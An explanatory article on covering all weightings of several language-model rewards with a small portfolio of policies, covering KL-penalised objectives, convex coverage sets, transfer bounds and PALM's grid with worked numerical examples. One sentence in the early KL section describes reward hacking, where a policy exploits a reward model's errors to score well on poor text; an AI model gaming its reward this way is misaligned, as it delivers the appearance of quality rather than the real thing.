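# Covering multi-objective language-model reward trade-offs with a small set of policies

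## What does it mean to cover every reward weighting with a few policies?

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model on several measures of quality at once. A developer may want answers that are helpful, harmless and brief, but these aims compete, since a thorough answer is seldom short. How much weight each quality should get depends on who uses the model and what for. Each weighting has its own best model, but there are infinitely many weightings, and training, checking and running each model takes time and money. A developer can instead build a small, fixed set of models such that, for any weighting, at least one does nearly as well as a model trained for exactly that weighting. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set a portfolio and presents PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), an algorithm for building one.

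The problem is older than language models and, like most of its vocabulary, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers in that field had long faced cases such as a reservoir whose operator wants to generate electricity, supply irrigation water and prevent floods.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability to every possible response y, and the model answers by drawing from that distribution. In classic reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the usual set-up for language models is simpler. An episode consists of one prompt and one response,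 and the reward comes once, for the whole response.

A reward function r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x on one quality. Some reward functions are plain formulas. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues set the brevity reward to zero for a wrong answer and to 1 − length/256 for a right one, counting length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A correct answer of 128 tokens scored 0.5. Other reward functions are neural networks that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. Kim and colleagues took their helpfulness score from one of these.

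Such a model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its score too hard can end up exploiting its mistakes. Training therefore usually includes a charge for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the already capable model from which training starts. The standard charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

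KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37. Training multiplies this figure by a strength β and subtracts the result from the reward. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small β, according to Lambert, leaves it more freedom to increase the reward. The penalty helps prevent reward hacking, in which, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the reward model gives high scores to poor or unnatural text.

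### Turning several rewards into one value

With d reward functions, a weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_d) sets how much each one counts. Its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all weight vectors is the weight simplex, which for two rewards is a line segment running from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and for three is a triangle. Linear scalarisation means adding up the rewards in these proportions. Writing R_i(π) for the average of reward i over prompts and over the policy's responses, the scalarised value of a policy is

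J_w(π) = w₁R₁(π) + … + w_dR_d(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Kim and colleagues allow any bounded penalty in place of the KL term, or no penalty. The optimum opt(w) is the highest value that any allowed policy reaches at w.

The weights mean little until the rewards have a fixed scale. In the mathematics experiment, raw helpfulness scores ran from about −25 to 11 and raw brevity scores from 0 to 0.73, so the helpfulness range was roughly fifty times as wide. Equal weights on the raw scores would have given brevity almost no influence. Kim and colleagues rescaled both rewards to the range 0 to 1 before applying any weights, and every claim about "all weightings" is relative to such a choice.

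Suppose a developer has only three policies to choose from, the two rewards are helpfulness and brevity, and there is no penalty. Policy A is thorough and long-winded, B is terse, and C is in between.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Value at (1, 0) | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Value at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

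A is best when only the first reward counts, B when only the second does, and C when they count equally. To find where the lead changes hands, write t for the first weight, so that the second is 1 − t. The three values become

- A: 1.0t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8t
- B: 0.3t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.9 − 0.6t
- C: 0.8t + 0.7(1 − t) = 0.7 + 0.1t

Each policy's weighted reward is a straight line in t, the first weight, and opt(w) is the highest of these lines at each t. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) draw the problem this way in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. A and C cross where 0.7t = 0.5, at t ≈ 0.71, and B and C cross where 0.7t = 0.2, at t ≈ 0.29. So A is best when t is above about 0.71, B when it is below about 0.29, and C in between.

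### Three sets of policies

Three different sets could claim to represent the available trade-offs, and it is easy to run them together.

The largest is the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. A, B and C all belong to the Pareto front, and so would a fourth policy with rewards (0.6, 0.75), because none of the other three matches it on both rewards. But no weighting gives this fourth policy the highest weighted sum. It comes closest when the first reward's weight is about 0.29, where it scores roughly 0.71 while B and C both score 0.73. Leaving it out might matter to people whose preferences don't follow a weighted sum, but not to those whose preferences do.

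The convex coverage set leaves such policies out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) first defines the convex hull as the set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector. A convex coverage set is then any subset of the convex hull that still contains, for every weight vector, a policy with the highest weighted sum. If two policies tie wherever either is optimal, one of them can be removed. In the example, {A, B, C} is a convex coverage set, and none of the three can be removed because each is the only optimal policy over some range of weights.

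The saving can be large. Hayes and colleagues note that the Pareto front and the convex hull often contain infinitely many policies, especially when policies may choose at random, whereas a finite convex coverage set always exists if the numbers of situations and actions are finite. That result is for rewards alone. A KL penalty changes the picture, because the best policy then has a known form, which Lambert derives for a single reward. Putting the weighted sum in place of that reward gives

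π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[(w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_dr_d(x, y)) / β].

The best policy for a given weighting starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with a high weighted score. Any change in the weights changes the resulting probabilities at least slightly, except in special cases such as two rewards that always agree. So if the policy can be any distribution over responses, nearly every weighting has its own optimal policy, and no finite set can contain them all.

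But most of those optima are nearly interchangeable, so an approximate portfolio can cover every weighting with fewer policies. Kim and colleagues describe it as a relaxed version of the convex coverage set, in which the policy for each weight vector only has to be good enough, not exactly optimal.

### How good is good enough?

The definition uses two tolerances, ε between 0 and 1 and δ of at least 0. A policy π is an (ε, δ)-approximation for w if

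J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·opt(w) − δ.

A portfolio is a finite set of policies that contains an (ε, δ)-approximation for every weight vector on the simplex. Different policies in the set can provide the approximation for different weight vectors.

Policy C alone is a portfolio if the tolerances are loose enough. Its loss is largest at the two extreme weightings. At (1, 0) it scores 0.8 where A scores 1.0, and at (0, 1) it scores 0.7 where B scores 0.9. The loss never exceeds 0.2, so {C} is a portfolio with ε = 0 and δ = 0.2. The relative loss is at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, so {C} is also a portfolio with δ = 0 and ε = 0.23. Both tolerances can also be nonzero, as with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.12, where the thresholds at the two extremes are 0.78 and 0.69 and C scores above both.

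Neither tolerance is satisfactory alone. A fixed allowance of 0.1 is minor when the best possible value is 1 and amounts to half of everything when the best possible value is 0.2. A percentage adjusts to the scale, but the loss it permits shrinks to nothing as opt(w) approaches zero. Kim and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they choose which weightings to train for:

- **Equal steps.** If the candidate weightings lie 0.1 apart, a nearest candidate to (0.95, 0.05) is (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight, an error of 100% in that coordinate.
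- **Equal percentages.** Demanding that every weight be within 10% of its target avoids this, but (0.99, 0.01) then needs a candidate whose second weight is within 0.001 of 0.01, and the candidates crowd together without limit as a weight nears zero.

They use relative precision for larger weights and absolute precision for tiny ones, and their guarantee has both a relative and an absolute error term.

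The multiplicative part also requires opt(w) to be non-negative. If the best achievable value were −1, a tolerance of 10% would require at least −0.9, which no policy could achieve. Kim and colleagues therefore assume non-negative optima for this part of the guarantee. The assumption is mild when the rewards are never negative, since the reference model incurs no penalty and its value is at least zero.

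Nobody knows the best language model for a given weighting, so Kim and colleagues replace the true opt(w) with the best value the available training method can reach. They use the term policy oracle for any procedure that takes a weight vector and returns a best, or nearly best, policy for it. Each use of the procedure is an oracle call, which often requires a full training run. They prove that if the oracle falls short of the true optimum, its shortfall adds to the portfolio's own error. In their experiments, "near-optimal" therefore means close to what the same training method would have produced for that weighting.

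Experiments cannot check infinitely many weightings, so Kim and colleagues sample test weightings, obtain a policy for each, and record the largest loss from using the best portfolio member in its place. This worst-case gap can be an absolute difference or a fraction of the optimum. Because it is a maximum over a sample, the true worst case over the whole simplex may be larger.

### What a portfolio is for

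Kim and colleagues give three uses, and the savings differ from one to the next.

The most obvious use of a portfolio is to serve many users with few models. A company whose customers want different balances of rewards could train a model for each customer, but it would then have to store, run and maintain them all. With a portfolio, it keeps only a few models, and every customer whose preferences can be expressed as a weighting of the chosen rewards has a near-optimal option among them. Once the company has measured each model's average rewards and any penalty, it can find the best model for a known weighting with arithmetic alone.

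A portfolio can also help a developer who intends to release only one model and does not know which weights to train it with. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may train with (0.75, 0.25) and, as Kim and colleagues point out, still get a model that behaves differently from what they had in mind. Roijers and colleagues had earlier drawn on decision analysis to make the general point that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who could hardly state an exact exchange rate between the chance of a cure and the side effects but can choose among the available treatments. A developer can likewise choose among a few candidate models. Only one will be released, but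 keeping the portfolio small still matters because each candidate may need human review and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

The remaining use of a portfolio is with steerable models. A steerable model is a single model or decoding procedure that takes a weight vector as input and changes its behaviour to match, so it can already produce any weighting on request. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from one policy per reward and combines the policies while generating text. This can work because, by the formula for π_w above, raising each single-reward optimum to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives the optimum for the weighted sum, up to normalisation. A new weighting then needs no new training, so a portfolio saves no training runs. But the provider still has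 to find out how the system behaves across its range, and users still have to choose weights. A portfolio helps both by giving them a short list of weight settings. The provider can examine each setting through its reward scores and sample responses, and can offer the list as presets to people who could not have named their weights.

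## Why can one policy serve many weightings?

A policy's answers don't depend on the weights used to judge it, so its expected rewards and penalty stay fixed as w changes. This is why the values of policies A, B and C traced straight lines in the earlier example. With three rewards, each line becomes a plane over the triangle. A small change in the weights therefore changes any one policy's value only slightly, so a policy that was best before the change is still close to the best after it.

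### Straight lines under a convex curve

In that example, with t as the first weight, opt(w) follows B's line up to t ≈ 0.29, C's line up to t ≈ 0.71 and A's line after that. The slopes of the three pieces increase from left to right (−0.6, 0.1 and 0.8), so the curve is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a chord between any two of its points never passes below it.

The same holds for any number of policies and rewards. Take a weighting u that lies between v and w, say u = λv + (1 − λ)w. For every policy,

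J_u(π) = λJ_v(π) + (1 − λ)J_w(π) ≤ λ·opt(v) + (1 − λ)·opt(w).

The line for the best policy at u also lies on or below the chord, so opt(u) does too. The argument still holds with a penalty, because the penalty lowers each policy's line by a fixed amount without changing its slope. Kim and colleagues also use convexity to certify that a portfolio covers a weighting without training a policy for that weighting. The chord is an upper limit on opt(u), so a policy whose value at u is close to the chord must also be close to the optimum there.

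The line of π_w, the best policy for w, touches the curve at w and lies on or below it everywhere else. The loss from using π_w at another weighting v is the vertical gap between the curve and that line at v. C's line runs along the curve between the two bends, so using C for any weighting in that stretch causes no loss. At t = 0.8, the curve is at 0.84 and C's line is at 0.78, so the loss from using C is 0.06.

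### The transfer lemma

Kim and colleagues bound this gap with a lemma that needs two constants. R_max is the largest value that |R₁(π)| + … + |R_d(π)| takes for any allowed policy, and f_max is the largest penalty, in absolute value, of any allowed policy. The lemma applies to two weight vectors w and v that satisfy

|w_i − v_i| ≤ ε'v_i + δ' for every i,

so each weight may be off by a fraction ε' of itself plus a fixed amount δ'. The conclusion is that π_w is a (2ε', 2(δ'R_max + ε'f_max))-approximation for v.

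To prove it, write L for the loss at v and split it by adding and subtracting values at w:

L = J_v(π_v) − J_v(π_w) = [J_v(π_v) − J_w(π_v)] + [J_w(π_v) − J_w(π_w)] + [J_w(π_w) − J_v(π_w)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy beats π_w at w. Each of the outer brackets compares a policy with itself under two weightings, so the penalty cancels and only rewards remain. With Σ standing for the sum over the d rewards,

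L ≤ Σ (v_i − w_i)(R_i(π_v) − R_i(π_w)).

For the loss to be large, then, the weights must differ and the two policies must also earn different rewards. Taking absolute values and using the assumption about the weights gives

L ≤ δ' Σ |R_i(π_v) − R_i(π_w)| + ε' Σ v_i|R_i(π_v) − R_i(π_w)|.

The sum multiplied by δ' is at most 2R_max, since each policy contributes at most R_max. For the sum multiplied by ε', suppose that expected rewards are never negative. Then |R_i(π_v) − R_i(π_w)| is at most R_i(π_v) + R_i(π_w), and the whole sum is at most the weighted reward of π_v at v plus the weighted reward of π_w at v. A policy's weighted reward equals its value plus its penalty, so neither of these exceeds opt(v) + f_max. Altogether

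L ≤ 2δ'R_max + 2ε'(opt(v) + f_max),

which is the claim.

The proof doesn't depend on what the policies are or how they were trained. It works for any bounded penalty, and for a menu of three policies as well as for all language models of a given size. This generality makes the bound loose. In the example, C is best at w = (0.5, 0.5) and loses 0.06 at v = (0.8, 0.2). The inequality with the two differences multiplied together bounds this loss by 0.21. The final form, with R_max = 1.5, ε' = 0 and δ' = 0.3, bounds it by 0.9, which is more than opt(v). The lemma is informative only for weightings that are close together.

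Under a KL penalty, f_max can be very large, because a policy may favour responses the reference model almost never produces. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, f_max can be replaced with 1. The proof only uses the penalties of π_v and π_w, which are optimal policies. An optimal policy's penalty never exceeds the weighted reward it gains over the reference model; otherwise the reference model, which has no penalty, would score higher. With rewards in this range, that gain is at most 1.

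### Rewards below zero

The relative part of the lemma relies on expected rewards being non-negative. Kim and colleagues assume only that opt(w) is never negative, which is weaker and not enough, because large positive and negative rewards can cancel in a weighted total while the differences between policies stay large.

The lemma's bound fails for two policies with no penalty, P with rewards (1, −1) and Q with rewards (−1, 1). The better of the two scores at least zero at every weighting. At v = (0.55, 0.45), P scores 0.1 and Q scores −0.1, while at w = (0.45, 0.55) Q is the better one. The weights differ by 0.1, so the lemma's assumption holds with ε' = 2/9 and δ' = 0. The lemma would then imply that Q scores at most 2 · (2/9) · 0.1, or about 0.044, below P at v, but Q scores 0.2 below P.

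An additive guarantee still holds. No weight exceeds 1, so the sum that ε' multiplies is at most 2R_max whatever the signs, and the loss is at most 2(ε' + δ')R_max. A developer can also add a constant to each reward to make all the expected rewards non-negative. This doesn't change how policies compare at a given weighting, but any percentage in the guarantee is then relative to the shifted optimum, which is larger.

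The relative part of the lemma may not apply to one of Kim and colleagues' experiments. They used prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, to train policies for four rewards, including coherence and safety. They standardised each reward so that the base model's average was zero, which they note does not make the rewards non-negative. This does not affect the losses they measured, which come from comparing trained policies rather than from the lemma. In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the lemma's condition should hold for any reasonable policy.

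### What a KL penalty adds

The transfer lemma has to allow for cases where a tiny change in the weights makes a completely different policy the best one. A KL penalty prevents these sudden switches if training finds the exact optimum among all possible distributions over responses.

Write r_v(x, y) for the weighted reward v₁r₁(x, y) + … + v_dr_d(x, y), and Z_v(x) for the average of exp(r_v(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. The formula for the optimal policy then reads π_v(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_v(x, y)/β)/Z_v(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

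r_v(x, y) = β·log[π_v(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z_v(x).

Now put this into the value of an arbitrary policy π. The terms in log π_ref cancel against those in the penalty, leaving

J_v(π) = β·(average of log Z_v(x) over prompts) − β·KL(π ‖ π_v).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π is π_v itself. So opt(v) is the term with Z_v, and the loss from using w's policy at v is

opt(v) − J_v(π_w) = β·KL(π_w ‖ π_v).

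Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves this identity for a more general case in which an agent acts repeatedly and chance affects what happens next. The divergence there is between the two policies' distributions over whole histories. For a language model that answers once, a history is one prompt and one response. Liu also cites earlier versions of the result. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a form that covers penalties besides KL.

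A bound in terms of the weights takes one more calculation, which is derived from the identity and is not a published theorem. For a fixed prompt, suppose the weights move in a straight line from w to v. This changes the weighted reward of response y by h(y) = Σ (v_i − w_i)r_i(x, y). At each point on the line, the first derivative of log Z is the mean of h under the optimal policy for the weights at that point, divided by β. The second derivative is the variance of h under that policy, divided by β². *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the same results for a single reward whose strength varies.

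For this prompt, KL(π_w ‖ π_v) is the gap between log Z at v and the tangent drawn at w. Such a gap is at most half the largest second derivative on the way, so

KL(π_w ‖ π_v) ≤ (largest variance of h) / (2β²).

It remains to bound the variance. Let ‖v − w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. Both weight vectors sum to 1, so the increases add up to half of ‖v − w‖₁ and the decreases to the other half. With rewards between 0 and 1, h then stays within an interval of length ‖v − w‖₁. A quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the squared length, here ‖v − w‖₁²/4. Averaging over prompts and multiplying by β gives

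opt(v) − J_v(π_w) ≤ ‖v − w‖₁² / (8β).

Halving the distance between two weightings cuts this bound to a quarter, whereas bounds like the transfer lemma's only fall by half.

A small example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy at w = (0.5, 0.5) keeps these probabilities, and the best policy at v = (0.54, 0.46) raises the first response's probability to 0.69. Using w's policy at v loses 0.0078, just inside the quadratic bound of 0.0080. Without the penalty, the best policy for any weighting that puts less than 0.5 on the first reward, even slightly less, always gives the second response. At v that policy scores 0.46, while the best policy scores 0.54, so the loss is 0.08, about ten times the loss with the penalty.

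Research on learning from noisy rewards has found the same change from linear to quadratic losses. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed a learner that chooses among a fixed set of actions under a KL penalty and must estimate each action's reward. A learner with a slightly wrong estimate is much like a policy trained for slightly wrong weights. Leaving aside the number of actions, they show that a mistake of size Δ causes a loss on the order of Δ²/β when Δ is small compared with β, but on the order of Δ when the penalty is very weak. Liu covers both regimes in one bound. If a policy is optimal for rewards that are too low by a total of Z over a history, its loss is at most twice the average of the smaller of Z²/β and Z. For two nearby weightings, this bound is also quadratic, but its constant is much larger than 1/8.

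### Counting policies for two rewards

For two rewards, ‖v − w‖₁ is twice the difference in t. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a developer wants to place policies at even intervals and accepts a loss of 0.01 at any weighting.

No reward can differ by more than 1 between policies, so the inequality that multiplies the two differences together gives L ≤ ‖v − w‖₁. If we allow a loss of 0.01, each policy can serve weightings within 0.005 of its own value of t. That is a stretch of length 0.01, so covering the whole segment takes 100 policies. With β = 0.1, the quadratic bound allows ‖v − w‖₁² to reach 8 · 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.008. Each policy can then serve weightings within about 0.045 of its own value of t, and 12 policies are enough.

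| Allowed loss | First-order bound | Quadratic bound, β = 0.1 | Quadratic bound, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 36 | 112 |

Kim and colleagues used a penalty strength of β = 0.01 in the mathematics experiment. For an allowed loss of 0.01, the quadratic bound loses its advantage when β is below 0.00125, because it then requires more policies than the first-order bound.

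The quadratic counts are also pessimistic because they are based on the largest possible variation in h. For two rewards, h is proportional to the difference between them, so the number of policies needed depends on how much that difference varies across responses. If its standard deviation never exceeds a fifth of the largest possible value, about a fifth as many policies are enough.

The first-order count of 100 is also pessimistic because it assumes even spacing. In the example with two responses and no penalty, two policies cover every weighting without any loss, since the curve bends at only one point. Convexity also keeps the number of policies small for any two rewards between 0 and 1. The slope of opt(w) in t is R₁ − R₂ for the best policy, so it stays between −1 and 1, and by convexity it never decreases. We can place a policy at t = 0, follow its line until it is 0.01 below the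 curve, place the next policy there, and repeat. Each step's length times the rise in slope across it must be at least 0.01. The steps have a total length of at most 1 and a total rise of at most 2, so the number of steps n is largest when they are all equal. That requires (1/n)(2/n) ≥ 0.01, so n is at most 14, and 15 policies are enough even with no penalty.

For two rewards, a small portfolio exists even without the KL penalty. The penalty helps by letting the developer fix evenly spaced weights in advance, without knowing where the curve bends.

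### Training that stops short of the optimum

The quadratic bound applies to π_w, which no training run produces exactly. In the mathematics experiment, Kim and colleagues trained each policy for 208 gradient updates, with four sampled responses per prompt. The resulting policy depends on the random seed, when training stops and what the network can represent.

Suppose the policy trained for w falls short of opt(w) by η. In the proof of the transfer lemma, the middle bracket is then at most η instead of at most zero, and the shortfall simply adds to the loss. The quadratic bound suffers more. By the KL identity, a shortfall of η means a divergence of η/β from π_w, and a divergence of that size can shift expected rewards by an amount proportional to its square root. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that makes this precise, leads to

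loss at v ≤ (√η + ‖v − w‖₁/√(8β))².

With β = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.01, a shortfall of 0.0025 raises the number of evenly spaced policies from 12 to 23. A shortfall of 0.01 uses up the whole allowance even if the weights don't change.

That calculation measures losses against the true optimum, π_v. Experiments use the policy trained for v instead, so the measured loss is a difference between two divergences, β·KL(trained for w ‖ π_v) − β·KL(trained for v ‖ π_v). *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* derives a difference of this kind for policies confined to a limited class. The difference need not shrink to zero as w approaches v, since two separate runs for the same weighting can produce different policies. It can also be negative, when the policy trained for w does better at v than the policy trained for v. Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with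 five random seeds, and the largest relative loss of their two-policy portfolios ranged from 1.2% to 3.7%. Part of that spread may come from the choice of weights, which also varied with the seed.

The sharper bound also requires the score to include the KL penalty, which it did in only one of their four experiments. They trained the HelpSteer policies without the penalty. In the other two experiments, they combined specialist models during decoding and scored only the rewards, because they could not compute the KL term without a separately trained policy.

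## How does the number of policies grow with the number of rewards?

With two rewards between 0 and 1, 15 well-placed policies keep the loss within 0.01 at every weighting, even without a KL penalty. Each further reward adds a dimension to the weight simplex, so a grid needs many more points to cover it. A grid with weights spaced 0.1 apart has 11 points for two rewards, 66 for three, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. PALM also starts from a grid, though not an evenly spaced one, and the proven upper bound on its portfolio size is a bound on the size of that grid.

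### PALM's grid

Small weights are hard to cover with either equal or proportional steps. Suppose a developer wants to match every weight of 0.01 or more to within 10%. An evenly spaced grid needs steps of 0.002, or 501 points for two rewards. Those steps are finer than necessary for larger weights, since a weight of 0.5 could be off by 0.05. Proportional steps avoid this, and 49 steps of 10% cover the range from 0.01 to 1. But each further factor of ten towards zero adds about 24 steps.

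Kim and colleagues cut the sequence off near zero. Their hybrid grid has a relative tolerance μ₀ and an absolute tolerance α₀, and each coordinate takes one of the values

0, α₀, α₀(1 + μ₀), α₀(1 + μ₀)², …, 1.

The steps are proportional above α₀, and the only value below it is zero. PALM forms every vector with at least one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest taken from this list, then divides each by its sum to get a weight vector. With μ₀ = 0.1 and α₀ = 0.01, this gives 101 weightings for two rewards instead of 501.

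The mathematics experiment used much looser tolerances, μ₀ = 0.4 and α₀ = 0.2. The list is then 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, with the last step shortened to end at 1. Pairing a 1 with each of these values and rescaling each pair to sum to 1 gives first weights of 1, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.57 and 0.5. Swapping the two rewards adds six more weightings, for 13 in all. At these settings, the grid is sparser at the ends of the segment than in the middle.

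To find a grid point near a weighting v, divide v by its largest weight, round every other coordinate up to the next value on the list, and rescale. In the 13-point grid, (0.7, 0.3) becomes (1, 0.43), then (1, 0.55), then (0.65, 0.35). Rounding adds at most α₀ to a coordinate below α₀ and at most a fraction μ₀ to a larger one. If the coordinates summed to s before rounding, they sum to at most (1 + μ₀)s + dα₀ afterwards. Since s is at least 1, rescaling gives

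|w_i − v_i| ≤ μ₀v_i + dα₀ for every i.

This is the condition in the transfer lemma, with ε' = μ₀ and δ' = dα₀. The best policy for w is therefore a (2μ₀, 2(dα₀R_max + μ₀f_max))-approximation for v, so the best policies for the grid points form a portfolio.

### The size bound

Let n be the number of values on the list. There are d ways to choose a coordinate that equals 1, and each of the other d − 1 coordinates can take n values, so the grid has at most d·n^(d−1) points. Ignoring rounding, n is 2 + log(1/α₀)/log(1 + μ₀), with natural logarithms. For μ₀ up to 1, log(1 + μ₀) is at least μ₀/2, so n is at most 2 + (2/μ₀)·log(1/α₀).

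PALM doesn't train a policy for every grid point. It searches for a smaller set that covers the grid and then prunes that set, and both steps use up some of the tolerance. Kim and colleagues divide a total relative tolerance μ equally between the grid, the search and the pruning. Setting μ₀ = μ/3 and α₀ = α gives their bound on the size of the portfolio:

|P| ≤ d(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1).

The theorem allows a relative error of up to 2μ and an absolute error of up to 3dαR_max + 2μf_max. With equal thirds, the proof gives a relative error of only μ, of which 2μ/3 comes from the transfer lemma and μ/3 from pruning.

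The grid has exactly n^d − (n − 1)^d points. There are n^d vectors with every coordinate on the list, and the (n − 1)^d that contain no 1 are excluded. Rescaling keeps the remaining vectors distinct, because dividing a rescaled vector by its largest entry recovers the original. For two rewards and n = 7, this gives the 13 points above. For four rewards, μ₀ = 0.2 and α₀ = 0.09 give n = 16 and 14,911 points, the size that Kim and colleagues report for their largest HelpSteer grid.

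The table below shows the figures for μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The last column is for rewards between 0 and 1, with no penalty and the largest possible R_max, which is d.

| Rewards | Size bound | Points in the grid | Absolute error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 557 | 285 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 232,000 | 60,919 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 86 million | 11.6 million | 0.48 |

Each new reward multiplies the bound by several hundred while the guarantee gets weaker. With four rewards, 86 million policies could still lose 0.48 on top of the relative error, on a scale where the best possible value is at most 1. Bringing the absolute error back to 0.12 requires α = 0.0025 and raises the bound to about 190 million. These numbers are useless as a training plan, but they show that the bound grows exponentially in d, with an extra factor of about 2^(d−1) each time μ is halved.

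### Covering rewards instead of weights

A bound of the same form dates back to 2000, when Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that, under very general conditions, a fairly small set of solutions comes close to the whole Pareto front. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) explain the argument in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, using a logarithmic grid laid over the rewards themselves.

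Suppose every expected reward lies between 1 and K. Cut each reward's axis into bands so that the top of a band is 1 + ε times the bottom. Two policies in the same box then differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε on every reward, and either can stand in for the other. Where several occupied boxes differ only in the last reward, only the highest matters. This leaves at most

⌈log K / log(1 + ε)⌉^(d−1)

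policies, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Without a penalty, such a set is also a portfolio. If one policy comes within a factor of 1 + ε of another on every reward, it also does so on every weighted sum, so the loss at any weighting is at most ε/(1 + ε) of the optimum. If expected rewards run from 0.01 to 1, K is 100 after rescaling. Setting ε = 0.1 then gives 49 policies for two rewards, 2,401 for three and 117,649 for four. These counts are far below PALM's, but the exponent is the same.

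Covering every weighting, which is all a portfolio has to do, can also take far fewer policies than covering the Pareto front. Perny and colleagues give an example with 21 states and 2²⁰ different reward vectors, all on the Pareto front and all of the form (x, M − x) with M = 2²⁰ − 1. The grid argument shows that 146 policies are enough to cover the front to within 10%. In fact about ten are enough, because each policy covers a stretch of length M/10. Two policies cover every weighting with no loss, because the reward vectors lie on a straight line and one of its two ends always has the highest weighted sum. At a tolerance of 1%, covering the front takes about 100 policies, but covering every weighting still takes only two.

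In *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves*, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis proposed a separate notion for this purpose, the ε-convex Pareto set, and observed that it can be arbitrarily smaller than a set that covers the front. They also characterised when one can be constructed efficiently, in terms of a routine that optimises weighted sums of the objectives. PALM's policy oracle is such a routine.

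### How much can better placement save?

The exponent is d − 1 when losses shrink in proportion to the distance between weightings, and (d − 1)/2 when they shrink with the square of that distance.

With a KL penalty, if training finds the exact optimum, the loss from using a policy trained for weighting w at weighting v is at most ‖v − w‖₁²/(8β) for any number of rewards. With β = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.01, every weighting needs a trained weighting within a distance of 0.089. An evenly spaced grid needs 136 points for three rewards and 2,600 for four, but ten rewards would still take about 32 billion.

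Without a penalty, even spacing loses this advantage, but a well-chosen set of policies keeps it. This is because of a result on approximating convex bodies by polytopes, which goes back to Dudley and to Bronshtein and Ivanov in the 1970s. Each policy can be treated as a point whose d coordinates are its expected rewards. The achievable set contains all such points, including those for mixtures, in which a provider picks one of several policies at random for each prompt. Including mixtures makes the set convex. The result then implies that on the order of δ^(−(d−1)/2) policies are enough for an additive error of δ, with a constant that depends on d.

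The construction is short:

- Surround the achievable set with a sphere that stays at least a distance of 1 away from it.
- Spread points over the sphere so that every place on it is within √δ of one of them. This takes on the order of (1/√δ)^(d−1) points.
- For each of these points, keep the nearest point of the achievable set.

To see why it works, take a direction u of length 1 and let y be the achievable point that is best in that direction. A ray from y along u hits the sphere at some x, and y is the achievable point nearest to x. One of the chosen points, x', is within √δ of x. Let y' be the achievable point nearest to x', and u' the direction from y' to x'. Going from x to x' moves the nearest point by at most √δ and changes the direction by at most √δ. And y' is best in direction u', so u'·(y − y') is at most zero. Therefore

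u·(y − y') ≤ (u − u')·(y − y') ≤ √δ·√δ = δ.

A weight vector has length at most 1, so its loss is no larger. If y' is a mixture, it can be formed from at most d policies. At any given weighting, one of those policies does at least as well as the mixture, so the portfolio can include them instead.

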